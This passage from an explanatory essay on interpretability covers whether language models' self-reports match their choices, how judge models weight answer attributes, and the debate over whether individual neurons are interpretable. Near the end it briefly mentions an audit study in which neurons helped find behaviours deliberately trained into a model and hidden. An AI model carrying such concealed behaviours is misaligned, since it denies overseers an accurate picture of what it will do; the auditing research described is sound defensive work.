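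Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's tastes, without the description drawing on whatever produces the choices. If so, the reports could be accurate in this experiment but wrong wherever the learned description differs from what produces the choices. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the exact figures matter less than the method.

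Later work suggests trusting the regression over the language model's own report when they disagree. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute that language models named as decisive with the one identified by a statistical model of their choices. The two attributes matched 57% of the time. When they differed, removing or equalising the evidence on each attribute more often had a larger effect for the one the statistical model identified.

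The same technique works on models that grade other models' answers. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to 87 attributes of an answer and found that one of these models, Gemma-4-31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to being correct. An older model from the same family gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Many of the 87 attributes probably overlap, and if so, comparing two weights is no more reliable than it was for medicines and diagnoses. An experimenter who writes the options can avoid this problem by varying each attribute independently. A lender that uses a language model to sort applications could do this with invented applicants, but not with its past ones.

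### From ten weights to billions

The mistakes trained people make with a ten-weight formula are only weak evidence that they will misread a neural network with billions of weights even more, because those mistakes had different causes. The economists overlooked the spread of outcomes when they saw a table but rarely did when they saw a graph, so their mistake came from the display. The bank's AI staff struggled with exponentials, which a computer can handle for a model of any size.

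The argument about suppressors and correlated features does carry over from small models to large ones, because these problems come from the data. A network trained on the same records has the same problems, and the example with x₃ shows that they remain when a curved model replaces a weighted sum. Haufe and colleagues add that the same weights can mean opposite things depending on how the features are related, so no method that uses only the model can determine which meaning applies.

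The other side replies that researchers can experiment on a network. They can switch off a unit, run the same case again and see what changes, as often as they like. These experiments show whether the lender's network uses an applicant's address, but finding out whether missed payments cause default would require an experiment involving borrowers. Experiments on a network therefore show how the model calculates, which a regression's formula already shows without any experiment.

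Such experiments can explain a network only if its units mean something. For years most researchers thought they did not, because a neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. In a well-known image model, one neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence, and that this neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, which also explains why it fires for foxes. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

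A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures use different measures. The older project studied GPT-2 XL, which allows a closer comparison. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons. Since the model has not changed, the rise must come from better tools, looser criteria or both.

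Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example that shows why the definition matters. One neuron adds the word "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in texts about who wrote one of the Gospels. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap used the second standard and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

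Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in a larger Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would separate passages about Colorado from nearly everything else. In a harder test, using the descriptions to imitate the neurons' strong activity word by word repaired 73% of the damage from switching those neurons off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

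Independent work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do, without requiring a second network. But Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that signals still overlap in the shared stream of activity that carries information between layers. Many probes read from that stream, so their directions could remain tilted even if signals did not overlap in the neurons.

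Even if nearly every neuron has a short, accurate description, as optimists expect, the network would only be roughly where a regression starts, with named features and a calculation anyone can trace. GPT-2 XL would have 307,200 such features, and people in the apartment experiments already did worst with eight visible weights. The weight on diagnoses misled even though "medicines" and "diagnoses" were clear names. Nanda raises a related worry about combinations, since a neuron for pointed objects might take part in something quite different when it fires together with another neuron.

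Readable units would still be an advance for people who repair or audit models. Orgad and colleagues propose judging explanations by the decisions they make possible. Shone and Dunlap's second study gives an example, in which neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into a model and hidden. Radiologists, however, want to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, as Orgad and colleagues note. They could learn this from a list of active neurons only if someone translated it into medical terms and checked the translation.
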